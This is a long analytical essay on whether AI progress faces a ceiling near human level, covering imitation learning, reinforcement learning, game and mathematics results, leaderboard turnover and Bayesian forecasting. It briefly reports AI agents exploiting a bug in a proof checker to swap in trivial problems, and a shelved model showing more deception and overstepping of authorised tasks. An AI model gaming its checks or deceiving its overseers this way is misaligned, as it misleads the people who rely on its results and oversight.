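Irreducible error limits every mind most severely in predicting a single event that depends on chance or chaos. A superintelligence asked for the weather on a particular day next year could do little better than quote past frequencies, which people can already do, so the ceiling for such predictions is near human level. A very close election may be nearly as hard to predict.

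Even when events are hard to predict, a small advantage can be worth a lot if it applies to many of them. After 100 even-money bets, someone who wins 52% of the time looks much like someone who is guessing. Over 10,000 bets of £1 each, their expected profit is £400, and luck would typically change the result by only about £100 either way.

Unpredictability limits a planner much less when the planner can choose what its plans depend on. In a discussion of *Superintelligence is not omniscience* on the forum LessWrong, one reader suggested asking a superintelligence for plans that don't rely on predicting unpredictable things. An engineer can't foresee each gust of wind, but can build a bridge that will withstand them all. *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* similarly argues that chaos would not stop an AI from outsmarting people, who have to cope with the same unpredictable world.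 Irreducible error sets no ceiling in mathematics, where a proof is either valid or not.

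## Learning from human data, and progress past human level

A language model begins by learning to predict text, nearly all of it written by people. It seems that a system that only learns to do what people do should end up about as good as they are. This limit would apply even in mathematics, where chance and chaos play no part.

### The imitation ceiling

In training, the model reads a stretch of text and gives a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. An algorithm then adjusts the model so that the token that actually came next gets a higher probability. Over the whole collection of text, the algorithm tries to make this quantity as large as possible:

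average of log p(next token | text so far)

A model scores highest when its probabilities match how often people continue a text in each way. Such a model reproduces human mistakes at the human rate. If 30% of writers get some fact wrong, the model gives the wrong version a 30% chance, and a program that picks tokens according to those probabilities will write it 30% of the time.

The amount of text is also limited. Models have been growing faster than the supply of useful new text, and Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that suitable text could run out within this decade. Models can write more, but there is some evidence that if each model simply learns from the output of the last one, performance levels off and can decline.

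### Predicting can be harder than writing

A perfect predictor of human text would need abilities that the writers don't have. Suppose a web page contains the line "8051 = 83 × 97". The writer only had to multiply two numbers, but a model that has read as far as "8051 =" has to find the factors, which is much harder when the numbers are long. Scientists writing a paper can copy down the result of their experiment, but the model has to predict it from the description of the method.

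Language models overtook people early on at predicting the next token in a text. In *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022) had 60 people guess the next token in passages from the web. The participants were right 29% of the time, compared with 56% for GPT-3, a leading model of 2020. Even a model about a thousandth of GPT-3's size beat every participant. Practice didn't seem to help, since the seven people who made more than 500 guesses did no better than average. The gap was considerably smaller for tokens that were whole words, so tokens that were fragments may have put people at a disadvantage. In a second test, 54 people estimated which of two tokens was more likely to be the actual next token, and small models again did better.

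Yet GPT-3 was much worse than an educated person at most intellectual work. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) suggests that models may predict well because they store more general knowledge than people do, and points out that good predictors may still plan poorly. A hard training task also doesn't guarantee that a model will learn the hard parts. A model of limited size improves its score more by learning common phrases than by learning to factor large numbers, because factoring helps predict the text of few web pages. So the training task doesn't limit models to human level, but prediction alone may not take them past it.

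### Combining many weak players

A model trained to imitate many people can outperform every one of them. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) works out when this happens and tests the idea on chess.

Suppose three players each know the best move in a different third of all positions, and elsewhere choose at random among ten legal moves. Each player finds the best move 40% of the time. A model that imitates the three of them perfectly will, in any position, give the best move a probability of

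(1 + 0.1 + 0.1) / 3 = 0.4

and each of the other nine moves a probability of about 0.07. If a program picks moves at random according to these probabilities, it finds the best move 40% of the time, just like the players. If it always picks the most probable move, it is right every time. A setting called temperature controls the choice. At a temperature of 1 the program follows the model's probabilities, and near 0 it almost always takes the top choice, which amounts to a majority vote among the players.

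Zhang and colleagues trained small models on records of online chess games between players below a certain rating. The records included the moves and results but not the board or the rules. At a temperature near zero, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both played at around 1500. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass those players.

Their explanation is that a vote removes only the errors that differ from player to player. Someone rated 1000 may play much like someone rated 1500 but with assorted blunders, which the vote cancels. Players rated 1500 seem to make the same errors as one another, so a vote doesn't remove them. In support, the researchers found less variety in the moves of the higher-rated groups. They also stress that their results are not evidence that a model can find solutions that human experts can't. Voting raised the ceiling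 by up to 500 points, but left it more than 1,300 points below the best human players.

### Rewards for results

In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, a checker scores each one, and training makes the high-scoring kinds of attempt more common. The quantity to maximise is now

average of r(attempt), over the model's own attempts

where r might be 1 for a computer program that passes its tests and 0 for one that fails. Nothing in this formula refers to what a person would have written. If a model solves a problem once in 200 attempts, and no person has ever solved it, training can make that success more frequent. Human text is still useful as a starting point, because a model that never succeeds gets no information about how to improve.

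AlphaZero, Google DeepMind's program for chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi, learned without any human games. Its neural network suggests promising moves, and a search then looks ahead from them and usually finds a better move than the network's first choice. The network learns to suggest the moves the search found, which improves the next search. Genewein and colleagues think language models may get around the shortage of text in a similar way, by using extra computation to improve their answers and then learning from the improved versions. They also report that over the past year the later stages of training, which often use artificial reinforcement-learning tasks, have begun to use as much computation as the initial training on text prediction, or more.

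### When nothing checks the answer

Reinforcement learning depends on a reliable score. A computer can check a formal proof, the result of a chess game or the output of a program, but it can't easily check whether a company's strategy is wise or a philosophical argument is sound. Ord notes that much recent progress has relied on rewards that a computer can verify, and that performance may plateau where no such rewards exist. He is not sure that even unlimited computing power would get current methods past such a plateau.

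Measurements of progress have the same bias. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds a clear acceleration on several measures. It seems to have begun in 2024 with the release of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. But the evidence comes mainly from programming and mathematics, and progress may not have sped up as much on tasks that are harder to check.

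Where no automatic check exists, developers can use human judges, or a second model that has learned to imitate their judgments. Human ability then limits the model again, but the limit is higher than it would be with imitation, because people can often recognise good work that they couldn't have produced, as most readers of novels do. Once the answers are too good for the judges to tell which is better, further training only rewards whatever impresses them.

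Automatic checks can fail too. Genewein and colleagues describe a simulated mathematics conference in which AI agents tried to prove harder and harder conjectures. One agent found a bug in the proof checker that let it replace a problem with a trivial one. Other agents copied the trick, although some protested and tried to alert the organisers. A model trained against a faulty check can become very good at exploiting the fault without improving at the task.

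### The abstraction barrier

Alexander Lerchner, one of Genewein's co-authors, has proposed a different reason why training on human data might hold AI back. People formed concepts such as force and cause through long experience of the world, while language models get these concepts ready-made from text. Models may be able to recombine human concepts but not form new ones, in which case they might be superhuman only in speed and memory. Genewein and colleagues call this the abstraction barrier and treat it as an open question.

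To illustrate it, they imagine a modern model trained on as much text as today's models, but text containing only pre-Newtonian science. They think it highly improbable that such a model could reason its way to general relativity or quantum mechanics. Demis Hassabis has proposed a similar test, in which an AI gets only the information Einstein had in the early 1900s and has to come up with general relativity. In 2025 he said no current system could do it.

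The pre-Newtonian example is weaker evidence than it seems, because no individual of that time could have worked out general relativity either. The theory took many people more than two centuries, and relied on measurements that nobody in 1650 could have made. A fair comparison would give many copies of the machine good instruments and plenty of time. Genewein and colleagues acknowledge that the human achievement was collective, and say that groups of AI systems might pass human level even if the barrier holds for each system alone. They also expect that any new concept would need testing against the physical world, which would slow progress but not set a maximum. Hassabis's test is more demanding, because Einstein took the final step largely by himself.

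The philosopher Margaret Boden distinguishes three kinds of creativity: combining familiar ideas, exploring an existing space of ideas, and creating a new space. Genewein and colleagues suggest that AI has so far mostly combined and explored. Their examples include automated theorem proving and Move 37, a move by the Go program AlphaGo that astonished expert commentators in 2016. But exploring a space as large as Go's can be enough to take a program well beyond human level.

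### How long machines took to cross the human range

If human level were a barrier, progress should slow down as machines approach the best people. AI Impacts has tested this by collecting the dates at which machines reached various human standards. Its *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) measures from 1957, when a program played at about a beginner's rating of 800, to 2006, when the program Rybka reached 2902, higher than any person before or since. It doesn't use Deep Blue's 1997 victory over Kasparov as the endpoint, because a player can win one match without being stronger overall. Grace (2015), in *The slow traversal of 'human-level'*, had counted about four decades up to Kasparov's defeat.

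Grace (2020) used the same method in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*. AI Impacts (2020) also used it in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet*, which concerns a test of naming the objects in photographs. The table adds two more games from a list by AI Impacts (2020).

| Task | Time machines took to cross the human range |
|---|---|
| Chess | About 49 years |
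| Go | More than 30 years |
| Draughts | More than 30 years |
| StarCraft, a strategy video game | About 20 years from beginner to high professional level |
| Naming objects in photographs | 3 years from untrained to trained person, after more than 14 years to reach the untrained level |

The gap in skill between a beginner and a champion is therefore large, and programs took decades to cross it in these games. Their slow progress within the human range was not evidence that they would soon stop improving.

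General-purpose models have crossed much of the range faster. *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone* (2026) places people and models on one scale, based on technical and scientific benchmarks. The average person scores 0.55, a level that models passed in late 2022. An expert in the relevant field scores 2.54, the same as Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, from 2025. A committee of experts scores 2.97, and a top performer, such as a Fields Medal winner in mathematics, scores 4.53. The expert is halfway between the average person and the top performer on this scale, and models went from the average person's level to the expert's in under three years.

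### Chess and Go since the champions lost

Chess programs gained about 2,100 Elo points between 1957 and 2006, or 43 a year. They gained another 656 over the next 14 years, or 47 a year, and by July 2020 the best program was rated 3558. Progress did not slow down at human level. The comparison is rough, because the early ratings come from poor sources and modern programs get theirs mostly by playing one another, but a small error would not change the conclusion. The highest rating any person has reached is 2882, by Magnus Carlsen in 2014. The best program in 2020 was rated 676 points higher, which means odds of about 49 to 1 in the program's favor. A forum post, *Superhuman isn't well specified*, puts the best programs at about 3700.

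The record in Go is even clearer. In May 2017 AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player. By October, a new version that had learned only by playing against itself could beat the May version in 89 games out of 100. That is a gain of about 360 Elo points in the five months after the program passed the best human.

It is harder to say how close these programs are to perfect play. AI Impacts knew of no upper bound to chess performance. The Algorithmic Bridge, a newsletter, reports that by 2020 a draw had become the most likely result between top chess programs, and that a human partner no longer added anything. Most experts believe that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw, so frequent draws may mean that programs are close to the maximum. But a draw shows only that neither side made a mistake serious enough to lose, and the remaining differences between players who nearly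 always draw can fail to show in their Elo ratings. Organisers of computer tournaments now start many games from lopsided positions to reveal those differences. Measuring directly how close programs are to perfect play would require working through the whole game of chess, which Genewein and colleagues consider out of reach even for a superintelligence.

In draughts, the best human players were close to the limit. In 2007 researchers proved that perfect play by both sides ends in a draw, and the champion Marion Tinsley had lost fewer than ten games in about 45 years. A program could beat Tinsley, but only narrowly. The best human chess players turned out to be much further from perfect play.

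### Mathematics in 2026

Games have fixed rules and a known set of moves, so they may be limited evidence about intelligence in general. Like games, mathematics has reliable checks, but it has far more room for new ideas. In 2026, AI systems settled several of the most famous open problems in the field, some with human mathematicians.

| Problem | Posed | Question | Result in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
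| Unit distance conjecture | 1946 | Given n points in a plane, does the largest possible number of pairs exactly one unit apart grow only slightly faster than n? | Disproved |
| Jacobian conjecture | 1939 | If a polynomial map passes a certain test at every point, can another polynomial map always undo it? | Disproved in three or more dimensions |
| Navier–Stokes problem | Prize offered in 2000 | Can the equations of fluid flow produce infinite speeds from a smooth start? | Proved that they can |
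| Unique Games Conjecture | 2002 | Are the standard approximate solutions to many hard problems the best that any fast method can guarantee? | Proved |
| Riemann hypothesis | 1859 | Do the zeros of a certain function, which govern how the prime numbers are spread out, all lie where Riemann expected? | Proved |

An answer can be much easier to check than to find, as the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture shows. To confirm it, a mathematician only has to check that the polynomial map's Jacobian determinant is a nonzero constant and that the map sends two different points to the same place, which means it has no inverse. Terence Tao noted in July that the counterexample, found by Anthropic's model Fable, is extremely quick to verify, and that a brute-force search would have been very unlikely to find it.

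These results are strong evidence against the imitation ceiling. The models cannot have copied the answers from their training data, because nobody had found them. A majority vote of mathematicians cannot explain the two counterexamples either, because there was no correct human answer to vote for. Many of the best mathematicians had worked on these problems, in some cases for generations and with a million-dollar prize available. In a field with reliable checks, then, the ceiling is above what the best individuals, and even the whole profession, had achieved.

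The results are weaker evidence of how capable a single AI system is. According to Live Science, OpenAI used about 10,000 agents for 88 hours to find its Navier–Stokes proof, which covers fluids under a smooth outside force. That is about a century of continuous work for one agent. The mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, who proved in November that the same can happen without an outside force, relied heavily on AI. So part of the achievement may be due to the number of copies or to human guidance. People also chose the problems, and a list of successes leaves out the problems on which AI failed.

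The proof of the Unique Games Conjecture bears on the abstraction barrier. Scott Aaronson reported on his blog in October that Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof introduces a completely new construction. A new construction within existing mathematics may still count as exploring in Boden's sense. But it is hard to describe as human reasoning done faster, because people who had thought about the problem for years had not come up with it.

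The same proof also sets a limit on what fast methods can guarantee. One problem it covers is dividing the members of a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between the groups. A fast method from the 1990s always achieves at least 87.8% of the best possible number. The conjecture implies that no fast method can guarantee more, unless every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve, which most experts doubt. Genewein and colleagues had noted that theory rarely identifies which problems lack good approximate solutions, and this proof does so for a whole family of them. But the limit applies to people as well as machines. It also concerns the worst cases, so a clever method may still do much better on the networks that people care about.

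### Uneven gains

The philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel would object to treating any of this as progress along a single scale of intelligence. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, they argue that nobody can combine the countless possible goals and environments into one score without making arbitrary choices. They expect AI to remain superhuman at some things and worse than people at others, without ever having abilities that resemble a human's overall. They think this is much more likely than a superintelligence that outperforms people at virtually everything.

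Recent measurements show uneven progress. *A Four Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) separates benchmark results into four kinds of ability. By summer 2026, models had passed every group of people in scientific knowledge and reasoning, although this may reflect recall more than the ability to do science. As agents, they were about level with skilled generalists. In fluid intelligence, roughly the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, they were probably ahead of the average person but behind experts. If the trend stays linear, models will pass the top human groups in 2027 and 2028, but some runs of the analysis move these dates by months or years.

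Chilson and Schwitzgebel warn against judging general ability by one kind of task, and this applies to successes in mathematics as well as to failures. Image-recognition programs can mistake one object for another after changes too small for a person to notice. This doesn't prove that the programs understand nothing, as critics have claimed, any more than optical illusions prove that people lack general intelligence. A model's failure at an easy office task is equally weak evidence that AI is about to reach a limit.

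Their argument also makes a general ceiling near human level harder to defend. If intelligence has no single scale, it can't have a single maximum, so anyone who believes in a ceiling has to argue for it field by field. That argument works for draughts and for predicting next year's weather, but it has already failed for chess, Go and solving well-defined mathematical problems. The question is still open in most other fields.

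AI has advanced furthest where a computer can check the answer, which fits Ord's suggestion about rewards. But mathematics and programming also consist almost entirely of text, and companies have worked especially hard on them, which could also explain the progress. If checking is what matters, better simulators should extend the gains to new fields. Genewein and colleagues note that wherever a good simulator exists, more computing power can produce more experience for a model to learn from. Medicine would be harder. A clinical trial shows whether a drug works, but it takes years, so an AI that learned from such trials might pass the best doctors only slowly, even if there were no ceiling near human level.

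## How quickly the best AI system is surpassed

Since 2023, people who follow AI have come to expect the best system to be surpassed within months. Several organisations rank models continuously, so this expectation is easy to check. But a steady run of new records would occur whether there is no ceiling on intelligence or AI systems are still approaching one.

### How long a leader lasts

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one score. Epoch AI finds that GPT-4 led the index for about a year after its release in March 2023. The second-longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* counts 17 changes of leader since February 2024, when Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4, and puts the median lead at about seven weeks.

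According to Epoch AI's record dates, thirteen models held the lead in turn, from o1-mini in September 2024 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. The lead changed twelve times in 635 days, or once every 53 days on average. OpenAI replaced its own model in seven of those changes, so the lead passed from one company to another only five times, about once every four months.

Many of these wins were very small. Claude 3 Opus beat GPT-4 by 0.3 points, though each score could easily have been off by several points. The first models whose margins of error lay entirely above GPT-4's were o1-preview and o1-mini, 18 months after GPT-4 came out. Leaders therefore last considerably longer if a model counts as surpassed only after a clear win.

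On LMArena, a public leaderboard where users vote for the better of two answers, leaders change even faster. Aigazine reports that a top model holds first place for about 35 days on average, and most former leaders drop out of the top ten in about seven months.

Rankings also differ on which model is best. In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranked OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra behind Claude Fable 5.2. The same month, *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked Astra first on 206 tasks from fields such as chip design and finance. Even the best model may not be good enough for a given job. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees.

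### The chance of leading for six months

Suppose that the lead changes every two months on average, and that the changes come at random. The chance that a leader is still ahead after t months is then

P = e^(−t/m)

where m is the average time between changes. With m = 2 and t = 6, this gives e⁻³, or about 5%. Measured rates give different answers:

| What counts as a change of leader | Average time between changes | Chance of leading for six months |
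|---|---|---|
| Assumed rate | 2 months | 5% |
| New top model on Epoch's index | 53 days | 3% |
| New top model on LMArena | 35 days | 0.5% |
| New top company on Epoch's index | 127 days | 24% |

"At random" means that the lead is as likely to change tomorrow whether the current system has led for a day or for three months. Actual changes have been more regular. If they were random, the standard deviation of the time between them would be about equal to the average, but for the twelve changes on Epoch's list it is 26 days, half the average. Under a distribution with that narrower spread, a new leader has less than one chance in a thousand of lasting six months.

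That figure is far too confident, because it assumes that the rate itself will stay the same. GPT-4's year at the top shows that it can be very different. Suppose there is a 10% chance that something changes and leaders start to last a year on average. The chance of leading for six months becomes

0.9 × 3.2% + 0.1 × 61% ≈ 9%

Two-thirds of this comes from the possibility that the pattern breaks, so a forecaster who wants a better estimate should spend less time refining the average and more time asking what could change it.

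### How fast capabilities are rising

The top score is a better measure of progress than how often the lead changes, because a company could produce four changes of leader by splitting one large advance into four releases. Epoch AI finds that the top score has risen steadily by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, compared with 6 points a year for models that don't reason at length. The rate of gain shows no sign of falling. The first six changes on Epoch's list added 13.7 points in 390 days, and the last six added 12.2 points in 245 days. In November 2026, *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reported a record score of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2, which is above the earlier trend for reasoning models.

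The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), finds that the acceleration came from one company at a time. OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024. Anthropic's roughly doubled in late 2025, which let it catch up. Many people attribute the second acceleration to AI agents that help with research, but nostalgebraist suspects that Anthropic got the benefit of large-scale reinforcement learning a year later than OpenAI. If so, each company has sped up once from the same cause, and there is less reason to expect a third acceleration.

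Growth in METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, has also sped up in recent years. METR originally found that the horizon doubled every seven months, or grew 3.3 times a year. *AGI Progress Journal* gives METR's February 2026 figure for the doubling time since 2023 as 122.6 days (interval 99.6 to 149.1), or nearly eightfold growth a year. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post, puts the doubling time for the most recent models at about 3.5 months. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, April 2026) reports that Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and that Lifland cut his to 4.5.

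The horizons are uncertain, but the doubling time seems fairly reliable. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for errors in the human completion times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But the growth may not carry over to ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) cites OpenAI's data on its own research tasks, where the horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations from METR's chart implied.

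ARC-AGI-3, which places models in unfamiliar environments without instructions, shows how quickly scores on a single benchmark can rise. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every environment and frontier models scored under 1%. By November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard set-up and 100% on one adapted for OpenAI's models. No later model can surpass it on the adapted set-up.

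### The fall in pretraining loss

Pretraining loss has no maximum score that a model can reach. It measures how badly a model predicts unseen text after the first stage of training, before reinforcement learning. People often express it as perplexity, whose logarithm is the loss. A perplexity of 10 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens.

In November 2026 OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 of its models since GPT-3.5, measured on a fixed sample of its own code. In a METR analysis, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the data. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. If the loss is measured in natural logarithms, perplexity fell about 2% a year before the change and about 14% a year after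 it. Given the usual diminishing returns, steady growth in computing power would not produce this acceleration.

OpenAI's models kept becoming more capable during the long period before 2026 when their loss barely changed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had nearly the same loss despite being almost three years apart, and concludes that OpenAI's progress in that period came almost entirely from later stages of training. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives the example of GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly equal losses but capability scores of 127 and 149. Anyone watching only the loss would have concluded in 2025 that OpenAI's models had hit a ceiling.

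The steep part of the curve also has more than one possible explanation. The forum user gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then solved the problem, so that two years of research took effect all at once. If so, the fall should slow when the backlog runs out. Ord worries that the shape of the curve may come from how OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz doubts this, but acknowledges that the sample of code was small.

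The capability indices did not bend as sharply as the loss did. On 5 December, METR suggested this may be because models differ in how much they gain from writing longer outputs, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). A model can therefore become much better at prediction without improving as much on tasks where it reasons at length.

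### Why a run of records cannot rule out a ceiling

Ord's equation for growth under a ceiling, given earlier, shows why. Dividing it by A gives the growth rate:

growth rate = k × (1 − A/K)

Without a ceiling, capability would keep growing at rate k. With a ceiling K, the growth rate is still 95% of k when capability A reaches 5% of K. A doubling time that began at four months would by then be about six days longer. METR's interval for the doubling time is 50 days wide, so this slowdown would be too small to notice.

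The slowdown comes quickly after that. With the same four-month doubling, capability would go from 5% of the ceiling to half of it in about 17 months, and would then be growing at half its original rate. A forecaster could have years of data that fit an exponential almost perfectly and still be less than a year and a half from the middle of the S-curve.

New models would continue to set records even if there were a ceiling on intelligence. Suppose each new model closes half of the remaining distance to the ceiling. The models would reach 50%, 75%, 87.5% and 93.75% of it, and each would be the best so far, though by a smaller margin each time.

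Faster growth cannot rule out a ceiling either. Ord describes an intelligence explosion that passes through four phases:

1. People do all the research, and capability grows exponentially at a human pace.
2. AI takes over more of the research. Each round of improvement takes less time, so the growth rate itself rises.
3. The rounds reach their minimum length, and growth settles into a new, much faster exponential.
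4. Capability approaches its upper limit and levels off.

An observer in the second phase would see progress accelerate and might conclude that there was no limit, even though one had existed from the start. Ord also shows that even rising growth rates need not lead to a runaway. If capability grew by 10% one month, 20% the next, 30% the month after and so on, it would still take forever to become infinite. He adds that nobody can tell from returns measured over a finite period whether a process will explode.

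If AI had a limit just above today's models, each new leading model should already be beating the last by a smaller margin. These margins aren't shrinking on Epoch's index, which is evidence against such a limit. But this evidence depends on the scale, as it does with chess ratings. A different way of combining the benchmarks could make the same progress appear to be slowing.

### Cost, computing power and data

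Progress could also stop because people can no longer pay for it. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) find in *The Price of Progress* that much of the improvement on advanced benchmarks required more expensive models. Kan and colleagues write that Claude Fable 5.2 already costs more than it is worth for many tasks. If few customers will pay for the best model, a company has less reason to build a better one.

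So far, prices have fallen fast enough to prevent this. According to Artificial Analysis, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol matched GPT-6 Astra in November at about 15% of the cost per task. The new GPT-6.2 Astra costs 20% less per token than GPT-6 Astra did. Customers who find today's best system too expensive may be able to buy the same ability for much less a few months later.

Growth in computing power is harder to sustain. Bogaart and colleagues report that the amount of AI computing capacity added each quarter doubles every nine months. Ten years at that rate would multiply the quarterly additions by about 10,000, but limits on money and electricity would surely prevent this. Progress would then depend on using computing power more efficiently, and much of that improvement depends on data.

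Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, measured the gains from better data and better methods separately. They trained small models with different combinations of the published training methods and public text collections of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data cut the computing power needed for the same results to a twelfth, and better methods cut it to about a quarter. If this holds at larger scales, a shortage of good data would slow progress more than a shortage of ideas about model design. But the experiment covered only small models, fairly easy tests and pretraining. It also suggests that companies can get much more out of data by selecting and filtering it better, so a limited supply of text may hold them back less than its size implies.

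### Companies that choose to wait

Companies can also hold a model back. Reuters reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in tests of alignment, meaning whether it behaves as intended. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model showed more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, the month after GPT-6.1 Astra had been due.

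Anthropic went further on 30 November, when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. It has also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. Six weeks is about a third of METR's doubling time. If all progress stopped for that long and then resumed at the same rate, the time horizon would be about 21% shorter than on the original path. But Anthropic is continuing smaller-scale research, and forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days.

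Longer delays are possible if companies agree on them. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed common limits, based partly on pretraining loss, that a company would not cross until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. In response, Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's loss curve and welcomed the discussion, but pointed out that loss doesn't account for reinforcement learning. As Lorica explains, a limit on pretraining would give companies a reason to get more out of reinforcement learning instead, and they could use the wait to find better ways to train.

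If companies agreed to limit AI progress and the limits worked, the capability curves would flatten. That plateau would not be evidence about how capable AI could become, though someone who believes in a ceiling near human level might take it as confirmation. Forecasters will therefore need to know why progress slowed before they can learn anything from the slowdown.

### The best released and the best in existence

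Public rankings include only models that outsiders can test. By Epoch's dates, OpenAI released o1 on 17 December 2024 and announced its successor o3 three days later, but did not release o3 until April 2025. So o1 had the second-longest lead on the public index, even though OpenAI had a better model for nearly all of that time. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI now also has an unreleased internal model, included in its loss data, that is well ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra.

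Delayed releases widen this gap. If Anthropic's pause lasts and other companies follow, the current public leader could easily remain first for six months, and the 3% estimate from past releases would be much too low. The best system in existence might still be surpassed every few weeks inside the companies, where no public ranking would record it.

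## How a forecast should change with evidence

New models would keep setting records for a while whether or not AI was approaching a ceiling, so one more record should hardly change anyone's opinion about the ceiling. Evidence supports a claim only if it is more likely when the claim is true than when it is false. Bayes' rule, named after the eighteenth-century minister Thomas Bayes, turns this into arithmetic:

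odds after the evidence = odds before × (chance of the evidence if the claim is true ÷ chance if it is false)

### Bayes' rule and the stall

Suppose that at the start of 2026 a forecaster gave a 40% chance that AI would stall near human level, meaning that it would never get far beyond the best experts. That is odds of 2 to 3. The forecaster also thought that an AI system had a 10% chance of settling a famous mathematical problem that year if a stall was coming, and a 50% chance otherwise. In May, an OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture. The new odds of a stall are

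2/3 × (10% ÷ 50%) = 2/15

or about 12%.

Forecasters have to estimate the 10% and the 50% themselves before applying Bayes' rule, and people who disagree about AI often disagree about numbers like these. Someone who expects a stall only where computers can't check the answers might have given the disproof a 40% chance even with a stall coming. Their chance of a stall then falls only from 40% to 35%. In the July interview *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), Ord calls the disproof impressive because it connected two areas of mathematics that nobody had known were related. But he says mathematicians also choose which questions are interesting and invent new concepts, and that AI has not yet shown this kind of creativity. Anyone who expects AI to stall at those abilities learned little from the disproof.

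### Why expected belief equals present belief

If 2026 had passed without such a result, the first forecaster would have had to move the other way. The chance of no result was 90% with a stall coming and 50% without, so the odds of a stall would have become 6 to 5, or about 55%. In January, the forecaster could already work out that a result had a 34% chance (40% × 10% + 60% × 50%). The average of the two possible later beliefs is

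34% × 12% + 66% × 55% ≈ 40%

which is where the forecaster started. This is true for any claim H and any evidence E:

P(H) = P(H if E) × P(E) + P(H if not E) × P(not E)

The first product is the chance that H is true and E appears, and the second is the chance that H is true and E doesn't. Together they cover every way for H to be true, so they add up to P(H). Yudkowsky's *Conservation of Expected Evidence* illustrates the rule with Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of condemned witches and described their trials in 1631. The courts treated a wicked life as proof of guilt, and a good life too, because witches pretend to be virtuous. Since the courts would infer guilt either way, how the accused had lived was not evidence of it. Someone who sees fast progress as the last burst before a plateau, and slow progress as the plateau itself, makes the same mistake.

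Now take a person who gives a 20% chance to superintelligence by 2035, and who sees an even chance that next year's models will raise this to 40%. If x is the person's belief in the other case, then

20% = ½ × 40% + ½ × x

so x must be 0%. The person would have to expect that disappointing models would rule out superintelligence by 2035 altogether. Hardly anyone expects that. If disappointing models would only lower the estimate to 10%, the right number today is 25%. If they would leave it at 20%, the right number is 30%.

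### Foreseeing one's own alarm

In *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes people breaking this rule when a new model comes out. They try a model such as GPT-4 and become much more worried that AI will cause a catastrophe. That makes sense if the model surprised them, but many had expected AI to improve about this much, so they should have been worried already. Carlsmith himself had expected language models to improve quickly, yet part of him was still surprised when he used one. He compares this to young men who go to war knowing that the trenches will be terrible, but don't really grasp it until they arrive.

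His main example concerns GPT-6, which did not exist at the time. Suppose someone gives an 80% chance that GPT-6 will be "scary smart", and would put the risk of catastrophe at 50% if it is and 10% if it isn't. Their risk estimate today should be

80% × 50% + 20% × 10% = 42%

But GPT-6 is far away and hard to imagine, so the person guesses that a scary GPT-6 would raise the risk only to 20%, and arrives at an overall estimate of 18%. Carlsmith shows how this could cost them money. They would agree now to sell a ticket that pays $100 in a catastrophe for $30 if GPT-6 is scary, because they expect the ticket to be worth only $20 by then. If GPT-6 does turn out to be scary, they will think the ticket is worth $50 but have to sell it for $30.

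Carlsmith had made this mistake in an earlier report, where he put the risk of catastrophe by 2070 at 5%. He had also given a 65% chance that sufficiently advanced AI would exist by then, so his figures implied a risk of only about 8% if it did. When he imagined facing machines that surpassed people in science, strategy and persuasion, he expected to be far more frightened than an 8% risk would justify, and he soon more than doubled his estimate.

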